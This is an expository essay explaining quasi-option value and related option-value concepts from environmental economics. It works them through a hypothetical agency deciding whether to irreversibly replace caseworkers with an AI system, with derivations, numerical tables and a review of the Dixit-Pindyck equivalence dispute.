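# Quasi-option value and the economics of keeping AI decisions reversible

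## Irreversible choices and the ordinary cost-benefit rule

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the extra value of delaying an irreversible step when the decision-maker may learn more before having to choose again. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in 1974, and Claude Henry developed it independently the same year. A decision is irreversible in this sense if it cannot be undone later, or can be undone only at a cost that matters to the choice. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, contrast destroying a redwood forest with destroying the last redwood seed. The forest could in principle grow back, but its loss is permanent for anyone deciding this year.

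Economists developed the idea for dams, forests and roads, but some decisions about artificial intelligence have a similar form. A government office can hand a public function, such as ruling on benefit claims, to a model and dismiss the staff who did the work, losing their experience. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run the model, but it cannot then recall the copies other people have downloaded. Each step brings an early benefit but may turn out badly later. The economic question is how much of the early benefit is worth giving up to keep the choice open.

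### Expected net present value

Governments usually judge projects by cost-benefit analysis, which compares the total gains and losses to everyone affected, measured in money. Before adding these up, the analyst has to adjust for the different years in which they fall and for uncertainty about their size.

One adjustment is for time, since a dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year because its owner can invest it. Discounting converts future sums into today's money. At a yearly rate r, an amount X due in t years has a present value of X / (1 + r)ᵗ, so at 9 percent, 100 dollars due in ten years is worth about 42 dollars now. The choice of rate can matter a great deal. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) put the present value of a proposed dam at $18.5 million with a discount rate of 8 percent, $13.8 million at 9 percent and $9.9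 million at 10 percent, a fall of nearly half from the lowest rate to the highest.

The other adjustment is for uncertainty. The analyst lists the ways things might go, works out the present value of each, and weights it by its probability. If pₛ is the probability of outcome s, and Bₛₜ and Cₛₜ are the benefits and costs in year t under that outcome, then

expected net present value = Σₛ pₛ Σₜ (Bₛₜ − Cₛₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

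The ordinary rule is to go ahead if this sum is positive. Zero stands for never going ahead at all.

Anyone who follows the rule is risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average outcome but not the spread around it. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between 50 dollars for certain and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, though most people would take the 50. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) uses the usual definition of a risk-averse person as its starting point: someone who refuses a fair bet, or one with an expected gain of zero.

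A 1970 paper by Arrow and Robert Lind gives the standard argument for why a government should be risk-neutral even if its citizens are not. When a very large number of people share the result of a public project, each person's stake is tiny, and the total cost of bearing the risk comes close to zero. Mäler derives a version of this result, in which society's aversion to a risk of fixed total size shrinks towards zero as the population sharing it grows. He also shows that the result fails when a project affects a public good that everyone enjoys in full, such as clean air, because each person then bears the whole risk, however large the population. Reiling and Anderson report a more practical objection from Richard Schmalensee, that the benefits of government projects tend to go to a fraction of society, so the risk may not be spread widely. Risk neutrality is therefore a reasonable starting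 assumption for public decisions, but it holds better for a cost to the treasury than for a harm to a particular group.

### Dams and wilderness

Decisions about American rivers made the rule harder to defend in the 1960s. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) traces this history through John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future. In 1958 Krutilla and Otto Eckstein published what was then the most advanced cost-benefit study of river projects. One of their cases was Hells Canyon, a gorge on the Snake River in the northwestern United States. They counted electric power, flood control and navigation, but they treated wilderness preservation as outside economic efficiency and so left the loss of a wild canyon out of the calculation.

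Krutilla changed his mind, and in his 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered" he argued that if people would feel poorer for the loss of a landscape, that loss is an economic cost like any other. He also pointed out that a society can still dam a canyon it has preserved, but can't get the canyon back after damming it. An analyst who compares "dam" with "no dam" as if both were equally final misses this asymmetry.

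The U.S. Supreme Court's *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967) concerned another dam on the same stretch of river, at High Mountain Sheep. The Commission, which licensed such projects, had approved a plan by a group of private power companies. The Department of the Interior had asked for a delay because its researchers were still studying whether salmon and steelhead trout, which swim through that part of the river to spawn, could get past a high dam. The department also argued that the region would have enough power from other sources to do without this dam until at least 1972 or 1973. Justice William Douglas, writing for the Court, said the Commission had assumed "that this project must be built and that it must be built now". The Court sent the case back because the Commission had made no finding on whether waiting would serve the public better.

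The department's request is nearly a textbook example of the problem economists would soon formalize. It seemed that little would be lost by waiting, the researchers expected to learn something directly relevant to the decision, and a dam built in the meantime would have made their findings useless for that site.

Five years later, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti put the irreversibility into a formal model. They looked for the path of development that maximizes the discounted benefits of preserved and developed land, minus the cost of investment. Their key constraint was that investment can never be negative, so developed land can never return to its preserved state. It follows that a planner should hold back from development that passes a comparison of current benefits and costs if the planner would soon want to reverse it but could not.

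For Hells Canyon, the condition had a large effect when combined with two trends. Fisher and colleagues expected the dam's benefits to fall as technical progress made other sources of power cheaper, and they expected demand for wilderness recreation to grow. On their central assumptions, preservation needed to be worth only about $80,000 in its first year to match the dam over the long run. They estimated the value of fishing and hunting alone at about $895,000. A traditional study would have favored the dam, because it would have compared that $895,000 with a constant annual benefit of $2.9 million from the dam.

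The model by Fisher and colleagues improved on the 1958 study, but its planner still fixes a path today based on current forecasts. They noted that a decision not to build can be revised later, for example if the long fall in energy costs ended, but they put no value on being able to revise it.

### Weisbrod's option value

Burton Weisbrod had already proposed a concept that seemed to fill the gap. In 1964 he asked readers to imagine a privately owned park with a unique resource, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner charges each visitor the most they would pay and still loses money. By the ordinary reckoning, the park should close. But some people who may never visit would pay to keep the possibility of visiting, and the owner has no way to charge them. Weisbrod called their willingness to pay "option demand". He thought it significant where purchases are rare and uncertain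 and where restarting production after a shutdown is very expensive.

The second condition amounts to irreversibility, and Krutilla drew on Weisbrod's paper in 1967. Reiling and Anderson recount the long argument that followed over whether this option value was anything new. Economists came to define option value as the most a person would pay now for guaranteed future access, minus the person's expected consumer's surplus, which is the average benefit from visits over and above the price of entry. Suppose that someone has an even chance of wanting to visit the park, and that a visit would be worth 100 dollars more than the entry fee. The expected surplus is 50 dollars. If this person would pay up to 55 dollars now to secure access, the option value is 5 dollars.

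The extra 5 dollars is an insurance premium, unrelated to learning, and a risk-neutral person would pay exactly 50 dollars. Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman argued in 1971 that this premium is always positive for risk-averse people, but Schmalensee showed a year later that it can be positive or negative. An option that is worth most when its owner is short of money works like insurance, while one that is worth most when its owner is already well off adds to the risk. Development projects can also carry option value, so a positive figure for the park would not be enough to decide in its favour.

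Reiling and Anderson concluded that adjusting public cost-benefit studies for option value was either impossible or unwarranted. Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, agreed that Weisbrod's analysis was flawed, because an option to visit a park is worth nothing if the owner can charge each visitor the full value of the visit. But he argued that the market failure Weisbrod had noticed is real, because owners cannot charge that way in practice and people who value a park's existence can leave others to pay for it.

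Weisbrod's concept, though, gives weak support to caution in irreversible public decisions, because the value it describes disappears whenever the government can spread the risk widely enough to act as if it were risk-neutral. Arrow and Fisher's 1974 argument does not have this weakness because, as Graham-Tomasi (1993) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*, they derived their result under risk neutrality, from the prospect of learning over time.

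### A benefits agency decides

A hypothetical agency that pays welfare benefits is deciding whether to replace its caseworkers with an AI system. All amounts are present values in millions.

A full handover saves 10 in the first year. There is a 0.75 probability that the system works well and brings a gain of 60 over the later years, and a 0.25 probability that it goes wrong and brings a loss of 120, for example through back payments and lawsuits over wrongful refusals. A gain of 60 is the present value of about 9.3 a year for ten further years, discounted at 9 percent. Once the caseworkers have gone, the agency cannot return to the old arrangement, whichever result it gets.

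The ordinary rule gives

10 + (0.75 × 60) − (0.25 × 120) = 10 + 45 − 30 = 25

The sum is positive, so the agency should hand over now. The expected value would fall to zero only if the chance of failure rose from 25 percent to about 39 percent.

The calculation assumes the agency is risk-neutral. This is reasonable for taxpayers, since a loss of 120 million spread over 20 million people is 6 each, but less so for claimants, since a wrongful refusal falls on one household. The assumption is still useful here because it rules out risk aversion as a reason for waiting.

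The ordinary cost-benefit rule also treats the choice as now or never. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its volume on environmental cost-benefit analysis, notes that most studies compare committing to development today with committing to preservation for good. Under this rule, the agency's alternative to handing over now is keeping the caseworkers permanently.

This matters only if the agency expects to learn more, and the probabilities do not show whether it does. If it will know no more next year than it knows today, it gains nothing by waiting, and the OECD chapter makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve. Suppose, though, that auditors are examining a similar system elsewhere and will report in a year. They have an 80 percent chance of issuing a warning if the agency's system is going to fail, and a 20 percent chance of issuing one if it is going to work.

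The agency can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update its 25 percent estimate of failure. A warning has a probability of 0.35 and should raise the estimate to about 57 percent, which makes the expected value of the later years about −43. A clean report has a probability of 0.65 and should lower the estimate to about 8 percent, which makes that expected value about +46.

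Weighting those two figures by 0.35 and 0.65 gives 15, the same as 45 − 30, and adding the first-year saving again brings the total to 25. Under the ordinary rule, an agency that expects the auditors' report and one that expects to learn nothing more get the same total and so make the same decision. But if the first agency keeps its caseworkers for a year, it can read the report before choosing, and the total of 25 doesn't include the value of that opportunity.

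## Quasi-option value: definition and derivation

More exactly, quasi-option value (QOV) is the value of waiting with the prospect of learning, minus the value of waiting without it. For the benefits agency, it is the value of keeping the caseworkers for a year when an audit is coming, minus the value of keeping them for a year when no new information is coming.

Arrow and Fisher came to quasi-option value through Allen Kneese's review of empirical studies of pollution damage, in which he complained that the studies treated a matter of probability as if it were certain. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they asked what changes when a planner admits that a project's environmental costs are uncertain. Their case was a wilderness area that a planner can develop but never restore. They showed that the prospect of learning what the wilderness is worth lowers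 the net benefit of developing it now, even if the planner is not risk-averse. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes that Arrow and Fisher accepted that the idea could apply well outside environmental economics.

Michael Hanemann later put their model into clearer notation, which he used in *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (1989) to study the properties of QOV. In *Option Value* (1989), Fisher and Hanemann use the same notation to derive the main result in a few lines, though they call QOV "option value".

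### The two-period model

A planner has a tract of wild land and two periods in which to develop it, the present and the future. Let d₁ be the share the planner develops in the first period and d₂ the further share in the second. Neither can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 1. Because d₂ cannot be negative, the planner can add to the development later but cannot undo it.

The first period brings a benefit B₁(d₁), which the planner knows. The second brings B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), where θ stands for whatever the planner does not yet know, such as whether a plant on the land has a medical use. Both amounts include the benefits of land left wild, and second-period amounts are present values.

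Fisher and Hanemann assume that benefits are proportional to the share developed, so developing half the tract brings half the extra benefit. If any development is worthwhile, full development is therefore best. The planner only has to compare d₁ = 0 with d₁ = 1 and pick whichever has the higher expected benefit over both periods.

They also assume independent learning, which means that the planner gets the same information about θ whether or not d₁ is the irreversible step. This fits their case, because people learn the value of a wild species by doing research on it, not by clearing its habitat. It also fits the agency's case, because its auditors are examining a system elsewhere, although some faults in an AI system may appear only through use.

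### The value of each first choice

Suppose first that the planner will learn nothing between the two periods. A planner who leaves the land alone now must still decide about the second period on the basis of averages. Writing E for an expected value and max for the larger of two amounts, the value of waiting is

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] }

A planner who develops now has no second choice to make, so there is no max in the value of acting:

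V*(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Now suppose that the planner will discover θ before the second decision. Hanemann marks the values in this case with a hat:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[ max{ B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) } ]

V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Acting now has the same value whether or not the planner later learns more, because the planner can't use the information by then.

Learning changes the value of waiting because it reverses the order of E and max. Without learning, the planner averages each option's payoff over the possible values of θ and then picks the better option, whereas with learning, the planner picks the better option for each value of θ and the average is taken over the resulting payoffs.

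The second order never gives a lower figure than the first. For any particular θ, the larger of the two amounts is at least as large as either one. The average of the larger amounts is therefore at least as large as either amount's average, and so at least as large as the larger of those two averages. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. The average of such a function's values is at least the function's value at the average.

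QOV is the difference between the two values of waiting:

QOV = V̂(0) − V*(0) = E[ max{ B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) } ] − max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] } ≥ 0

Quasi-option value is zero when the same option is best for every possible θ, because learning about θ could not change the planner's choice. It is positive when each option has a positive probability of being strictly better than the other.

### The agency's decision with full learning

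For the agency, d₁ = 1 means handing over now and d₁ = 0 means keeping the caseworkers for a year. As before, handing over yields 10 in the first year, then 60 with probability 0.75 or −120 with probability 0.25, while keeping the caseworkers yields 0.

If the agency waits and learns nothing, it faces the same average next year as today, 45 − 30 = 15. That is better than 0, so it hands over a year late and has lost the first year's saving for no purpose. If it waits and learns for certain whether the system works, it hands over in the good case and refuses in the bad one, which gives

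(0.75 × 60) + (0.25 × 0) = 45

| | Hand over now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 25 | 15 |
| Full learning | 25 | 45 |

QOV is 45 − 15 = 30. Without learning, waiting is worse than handing over by 10, and with full learning it is better by 20. Following the ordinary rule and handing over is therefore right for an agency that expects no new information, but wrong for one that expects full learning.

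The prospect of learning would be no reason to wait if the agency could undo the handover. If it could rehire the same caseworkers at the end of the first year at no cost and avoid the whole loss of 120, handing over now would be worth 10 + 45 = 55. The agency would collect the first year's saving and still be able to act on the news, so it should start at once.

### A charge on acting now

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, describe QOV as a shadow tax on development, a charge that nobody pays but that an analyst can subtract to correct a calculation that ignores learning. Here, that calculation values handing over at 25 and waiting at 15. Subtracting the QOV of 30 from 25 leaves −5, which is 20 below the value of waiting, the same gap as in the full analysis.

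They wrote the paper in reply to Myrick Freeman, who had argued in 1984 that QOV need not be positive. They thought Freeman had confused QOV with the net advantage of waiting, V̂(0) − V̂(1), which can be negative. If the handover saved 40 in the first year, acting now would be worth 55 and waiting would still be worth 45, so the net advantage of waiting would be −10, but QOV would still be 30.

Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual, so an irreversible action can still be worth taking. An agency with a first-year saving of 40 should dismiss its caseworkers now, even though it can't get them back and would learn something by waiting. So should an agency that saves only 10 but puts the chance of failure at 5 percent, because acting now is worth 10 + 57 − 6 = 61, while waiting for certain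 knowledge is worth 57.

Fisher and Hanemann agreed with Freeman that an analyst cannot estimate quasi-option value (QOV) separately and then add it to a cost-benefit study. QOV is a result of an analysis that models the later decision correctly. If waiting is worth 45 in such an analysis, that figure already includes QOV, and adding another 30 for it would count the same benefit twice.

### Henry and the use of averages

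Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), which considers whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their expected values will take irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral. He called this the "irreversibility effect". Henry wrote a second paper that year, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Linnemer (2026), in *Man of Merit*, recalls that Henry combined theory of this kind with detailed case studies of environmental decisions throughout the 1970s.

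Analysts commonly replace an uncertain quantity with its average. This is often harmless, because expected net present value is a weighted sum and using the average benefit gives the right average result. The shortcut fails when a later choice will depend on how things turned out.

Suppose the agency's analyst replaces the two possible values for the later years, 60 or −120, with their average of 15. If the system were certain to bring 15, no report could make the agency turn it down, so it would have no reason to wait. The analyst therefore values waiting at 15, when an agency that will learn the truth should value it at 45. The value of handing over now is 25 either way, because an agency that has already handed over gets the average whatever it learns. Since the error can only lower the estimated value of waiting, it always biases the comparison towards the irreversible choice.

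When a decision is all-or-nothing, a planner who would wait with no prospect of learning will therefore also wait if learning is possible, and some planners who would otherwise act will wait too. Fisher and Hanemann write this as d̂₁ ≤ d₁*, where d̂₁ is the best first-period choice with learning and d₁* is the best choice without it. In the agency's case, the prospect of full learning changes the decision whenever the first-year saving is between 0 and 30.

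### The break-even present benefit

The upper end of that range is the break-even present benefit, the largest first-period benefit worth forgoing to keep the choice open. The general formula for it takes only a little algebra to derive.

Let b be the first-period benefit of acting, B₁(1) − B₁(0), and let X be the later gain or loss from having acted, B₂(1, θ) − B₂(0, θ). Waiting is better than acting if V̂(0) is greater than V̂(1). Substituting the two formulas and rearranging, this is true when

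b < E[max{X, 0}] − E[X]

In any outcome where X is positive, the two terms on the right are equal and cancel out. Where X is negative, the first term is zero, and subtracting X leaves the size of the loss. The right-hand side is therefore an average over losses alone:

break-even present benefit = E[max{−X, 0}]

Giving up a present benefit is worthwhile if it is no larger than the expected loss that a later refusal would avoid. For the agency, that expected loss is 0.25 × 120 = 30, three times what the handover saves in its first year.

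The break-even of 30 doesn't depend on the size of the gain. If a working system were worth 600 instead of 60, an agency that waited a year would still collect the full 600. This assumes that a year's delay costs the agency only the first year's saving and doesn't reduce what comes later.

The formula also gives the chance of failure below which the agency should act now rather than wait. With a first-year saving of 10 and a possible loss of 120, that threshold is 10/120, or about 8 percent. Under the ordinary rule, the agency would hand over immediately at any chance of failure below about 39 percent. Between 8 and 39 percent, it would do better to wait, provided that it will learn the truth within the year.

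In the agency's case the break-even and QOV are both 30, but they are not always equal. If the expected later benefit E[X] is zero or more, an agency with no prospect of learning would go ahead next year, so V*(0) includes E[X] and the two formulas are identical. If E[X] is negative, that agency would never go ahead, and the break-even is larger than QOV by the expected loss. The two-outcome model in Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper has the same two cases.

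Suppose the chance of failure is 40 percent. The expected later benefit is then 36 − 48 = −12. The break-even is 0.4 × 120 = 48, but QOV is only 36, the value of being able to go ahead after good news. The remaining 12 is the handover's expected loss in the later years, which is a reason against it even if the agency never learns anything more.

### Imperfect information

Few agencies can expect to learn for certain whether a system will fail. Suppose instead that an inquiry detects trouble with probability s if the system is going to fail, and never raises a false alarm. The agency refuses after a warning and otherwise goes ahead. It still suffers the loss if the inquiry misses the trouble, which has a probability of 0.25 × (1 − s), so waiting is worth

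45 − 0.25 × (1 − s) × 120 = 15 + 30s

Handing over is worth 15 plus the first-year saving, so the break-even saving is 30s, where s is the share of failures the inquiry would catch. An inquiry that catches half of all failures justifies giving up to 15, and one that catches a tenth justifies giving up to 3. Since the agency would have to forgo 10, it should wait only if the inquiry would catch more than a third of failures. The break-even depends as much on the quality of the inquiry as on the size of the possible loss. An agency that postpones a handover without arranging an inquiry has an s close to zero, so it gives up 10 and gets very little in return.

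The auditors in the original example are less reliable than this, because besides missing a fifth of failures they raise false alarms about a fifth of working systems. The agency should refuse after a warning and hand over after a clean report. A clean report on a working system has a probability of 0.60, and a clean report on a failing one has a probability of 0.05. Waiting is therefore worth

(0.60 × 60) − (0.05 × 120) = 30

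This still beats handing over now, but only by 5. QOV and the break-even have both fallen to 15, half their value under full learning. The failures that the auditors miss account for 6 of the lost 15, and the false alarms, which lead the agency to turn down working systems, account for the other 9. If the auditors issued warnings for more than about 53 percent of working systems, the agency would do better to go ahead despite the warnings. The report could not then change its decision, and the break-even would be zero.

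Graham-Tomasi proves that better information is never worth less to someone who makes the best use of it, whatever their attitude to risk. Information for a decision about a forest could improve, for instance, if scientists tested a plant in a clinical trial and not just on laboratory rats. No information is better than certain knowledge, so the agency should give up at most 30 for any inquiry.

The inquiry may also cost money. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accept that information usually takes effort and resources to acquire, and that a planner shouldn't buy it for more than its expected value. Waiting for the auditors is worth 5 more than handing over now, so the agency could pay up to 5 for their report. At any higher price, it should hand over immediately.

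### A wild relative of corn

In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann estimated QOV for a partly hypothetical case. Researchers had found a wild grass related to corn in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. The grass is immune to several major corn viruses and is perennial, whereas farmers must replant ordinary corn every year. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, had noted that the area was due for development. They estimated that a successful perennial hybrid could save American farmers around $4 billion a year, based on planting costs of about $150 a hectare over 28 million hectares.

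For the later estimate, Fisher and Hanemann used simplified supply and demand curves for American corn. With existing seed, the supply curve starts at a price of about $1.97 a bushel. They assumed that a new variety could at best lower this to $1.25, which would be worth $6.82 billion a year to producers and consumers combined. They assumed a 25 percent chance of any benefit, which gave preservation an expected future benefit of $0.763 billion. For developing the land, they assumed a maximum benefit of $7 billion and a 90 percent chance of some gain, which gave an expected future benefit of $3.111 billion. All the figures are annual and undiscounted.

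On average, development was worth about four times as much as preservation in the future period. QOV was still $0.328 billion, because in some outcomes the corn would be worth more than the development. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop the land for any present gain, while one who accounted for it would require a present gain of more than $0.328 billion. QOV equals this break-even gain here, as it does for the agency, because the irreversible choice has the higher expected future benefit.

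The result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of the mountainside's value. Fisher and Hanemann assumed the probabilities, and they chose the $7 billion to match the scale of the possible benefit from corn, though it is a very large sum for one remote tract. A smaller sum would have raised the break-even, because the planner would have regretted development in more of the possible outcomes. They also admitted to "cheating", since researchers had already found the grass, and suggested reading the result as the option value in 1976, the year before the discovery.

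They proposed a second way to measure QOV, which was to ask the planner in a survey how much they would pay for information about future benefits if it were to arrive before the second decision and the land were still undeveloped. The question is complicated, but it was meant for an experienced official, not a member of the public.

Estimates from real decisions are scarce, but the OECD chapter describes two. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty about the value of tropical forests in Costa Rica justified more conservation, but that it mattered considerably less than more conventional questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) used a survey about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, to estimate how much less people would pay for a cleaner lake if they had to commit now instead of taking a year to learn more.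 The difference was more than 75 percent of the average amount that people would pay, although the sample was only 158.

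## Other quantities that go by similar names

Investment economists use "option value" for a quantity close but not identical to QOV, and the OECD chapter calls this overlap confusing. Decision theorists also have a "value of information". For the benefits agency, these quantities range from 15 to 30, and if it uses the wrong one, it may overpay for an audit or make the wrong decision about the handover.

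All of these quantities can be calculated from the four basic values in the example: 25 for handing over now, 45 for waiting a year with full learning, 15 for waiting a year with no learning, and 0 for keeping the caseworkers permanently.

### Simple option value

An analyst who treats the handover as now or never leaves out both the agency's ability to hand over next year and what it may learn by then. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, values the two separately. QOV is the value of what the agency may learn. Simple option value (SOV) is the value of being able to act later if the agency postpones and learns nothing new. SOV is unrelated to Weisbrod's option value, which depends on risk aversion.

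SOV = (value of waiting without learning) − (value of never acting) = 15 − 0 = 15

With the QOV of 30, this adds up to 45, the full advantage of waiting over never handing over. The expected net present value (NPV) of 25 is the advantage of handing over now, again compared with never. Traeger's rule follows directly:

act now only if NPV > QOV + SOV

Since 25 is less than 45, the agency should wait.

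Leaving SOV out can reverse the answer. Suppose the handover saved 20 in its first year, which would raise the NPV to 35. An agency that compared this with the QOV of 30 would hand over, even though waiting is worth 45. It would make the same mistake at any first-year saving between 15 and 30. An agency that waits a year doesn't lose the whole NPV, because most of it will still be available next year.

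### The Dixit–Pindyck option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized a related idea in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared a firm's chance to invest with a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option, and the value of that option is part of the cost of investing.

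Pindyck (1990) illustrates this in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an NPV of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen has an expected NPV of $386, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86. The firm should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642, whereas under the now-or-never rule it would build at any cost below $1,100.

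The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the net gain from being able to choose "now or later" with learning, compared with "now or never":

max{now, wait and learn} − max{now, never} = max{25, 45} − max{25, 0} = 20

The decision-maker should wait if the figure is positive. If it is zero, the ordinary rule applies, and the project should go ahead if its NPV is positive. The agency's figure is 20, so the agency should wait under this rule too.

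The first-year saving affects the Dixit–Pindyck value but not QOV. If the saving rose from 10 to 20, that value would fall from 20 to 10, because waiting would mean giving up more. QOV would still be 30, because both agencies in the comparison have given up the first year's saving.

### The value of information

Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that QOV is a conditional value of information. It is what learning is worth to someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step.

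The unconditional value of information is the agency's gain from the prospect of learning when it can choose its best first step with or without that prospect. If it expects to learn nothing, it hands over now and gets 25. If it expects to learn the truth, it waits and gets 45. The prospect of learning is therefore worth 20, which is the most the agency should pay for it. The other 10 of the QOV offsets the first-year saving lost by waiting. For the same reason, the agency should pay at most 5 for the auditors' imperfect report, which had a QOV of 15.

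Fisher and Hanemann compare the two quantities case by case and find that QOV is never the smaller of the two. They are equal if the planner would wait even without the prospect of learning. If the planner would act now regardless, the information is worth nothing, though QOV can still be positive. If the prospect of learning changes the decision from acting to waiting, as it does for the agency, QOV is larger by the amount an uninformed planner would lose by waiting. Hanemann adds in his abstract that some of his conclusions need modifying when a planner can choose any scale of development rather than all or nothing.

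The value of information and the Dixit–Pindyck value are both 20 here, but they differ if delay has an advantage besides learning. Suppose the supplier adds a surcharge this year, so handing over now brings a net loss of 5 in the first year. Handing over now is then worth 10, and handing over next year without new information is worth 15. The value of information is 45 − 15 = 30, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is 45 − 10 = 35. The extra 5 comes from avoiding the surcharge.

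### The dispute over equivalence

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, published in 2000, argued that QOV and the Dixit–Pindyck value are formally equivalent. He reasoned that postponing a project is valuable only because the planner learns in the meantime, and that the information is valuable only because the planner can postpone. If he was right, environmental economists would have a "license" to borrow from the much larger literature on investment, including the theory of financial options.

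Fisher's proof rewrites both parts of the Dixit–Pindyck formula in the notation of the environmental model, subtracts one from the other, and cancels the terms they share. But each part is the larger of two amounts, and the terms cancel only if waiting gives the larger amount in both. For the agency, the larger amount with learning is 45, from waiting, and the larger amount without learning is 25, from acting. The difference is 20, but Fisher's cancellation would give 30. He also let the planner in the "now or never" part develop the land later, which a now-or-never choice should not allow. Without the faulty cancellation, his formula gives the unconditional value of information.

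Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected the claim. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into QOV and a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from delay when nothing new will be learned. For the agency, the pure postponement value is 15 − 25 = −10. Adding this to the QOV of 30 gives the correct Dixit–Pindyck value of 20. Their paper appeared in a journal in 2005. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded in a 2005 reply that the two values are equal only in special cases.

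Fisher's result does hold in some of those cases. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, point out that the values can be equal when a planner with no prospect of learning would also wait in the first period, a case that Mensink and Requate left out. They are equal there only if SOV is zero, meaning that being able to act later without new information adds nothing. An agency that puts the chance of failure at 40 percent meets both conditions.

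Traeger's formula covers every case:

Dixit–Pindyck value = QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0} − min{V̂(0) − V̂(1), 0}

Here V̂(0) and V̂(1) are, as before, the values of waiting and acting when the agency expects to learn. The last term matters only if acting now is better. Mensink and Requate had assumed that an informed planner would wait. With a first-year saving of 40, their sum would give 30 + (15 − 55) = −10, but an option's value can't be negative, because nobody has to use it. Traeger's last term adds back the 10, which makes the value zero.

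| Agency's situation | NPV | QOV | SOV | Dixit–Pindyck value | Value of information | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 20 | Wait |
| First-year saving of 40 | 55 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Hand over now |
| First-year loss of 5 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 30 | Wait |
| 40 percent chance of failure | −2 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 | Wait |

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* recommends that applied economists use the Dixit–Pindyck value and drop QOV. In a version of the widget factory with every price and cost doubled, it finds a Dixit–Pindyck value of 173 and a QOV of 227. Only the 173 reflects the income the firm gives up by waiting, and an analyst deciding with QOV must correct it with SOV. The paper also rejects Hanemann's finding that QOV is at least as large as the value of information. This objection seems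 mistaken because it treats the Dixit–Pindyck value as the value of information. In the surcharge case, the value of information does not exceed the QOV of 30, although the Dixit–Pindyck value of 35 does.

The recommendation is reasonable if the only question is whether to act today. Traeger also considers the Dixit–Pindyck value the more direct decision rule, but he thinks QOV and SOV together are more informative about the trade-off. The agency's 20 is a gain of 30 from learning minus a loss of 10 from delay. An agency deciding how thorough an inquiry to arrange needs to see the 30 separately, since a better inquiry can raise only that part.

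### How far benefits must exceed costs

The two-period model allows one delay and one piece of news, but many projects can be put off indefinitely while information keeps arriving. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) works out the best time to start such a project. One example is a canal through Everglades National Park, where the cost of the canal would include the lost recreation.

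Let I be the one-off cost of the project and W the present value of its benefits if it started today. The decision-maker knows W now, but its future yearly percentage changes are random, with standard deviation σ (the volatility). The payout rate δ is the share of W that a completed project yields each year, which the decision-maker gives up by waiting. The interest rate is r.

In Pindyck's version of the model, the opportunity to invest is worth aW^β until the decision-maker uses it. The constant a depends on the cost, and β is the percentage by which the opportunity gains value when W rises by 1 percent. It is the positive solution of

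½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

which is

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{ [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² }

As long as the payout rate is positive, β is greater than 1.

Let H be the level of W at which the decision-maker should invest. At that level, keeping the opportunity and using it must be worth the same, so aH^β = H − I. The two values must also be rising at the same rate, or a slightly different threshold would do better, so βaH^(β−1) = 1. Multiplying both sides of this second condition by H/β gives aH^β = H/β. The two conditions together give H/β = H − I, and therefore

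H = [β/(β − 1)] × I

Pindyck's main example uses an interest rate r of 4 percent, a payout rate δ of 4 percent and a volatility σ of 20 percent. Since r − δ is zero and σ² is 0.04, β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The factor β/(β − 1) is also 2, so with a cost of 100, a decision-maker should wait until the benefits are worth 200. At 150, investing would bring a net gain of 50, but keeping the option to invest later is worth about 56.

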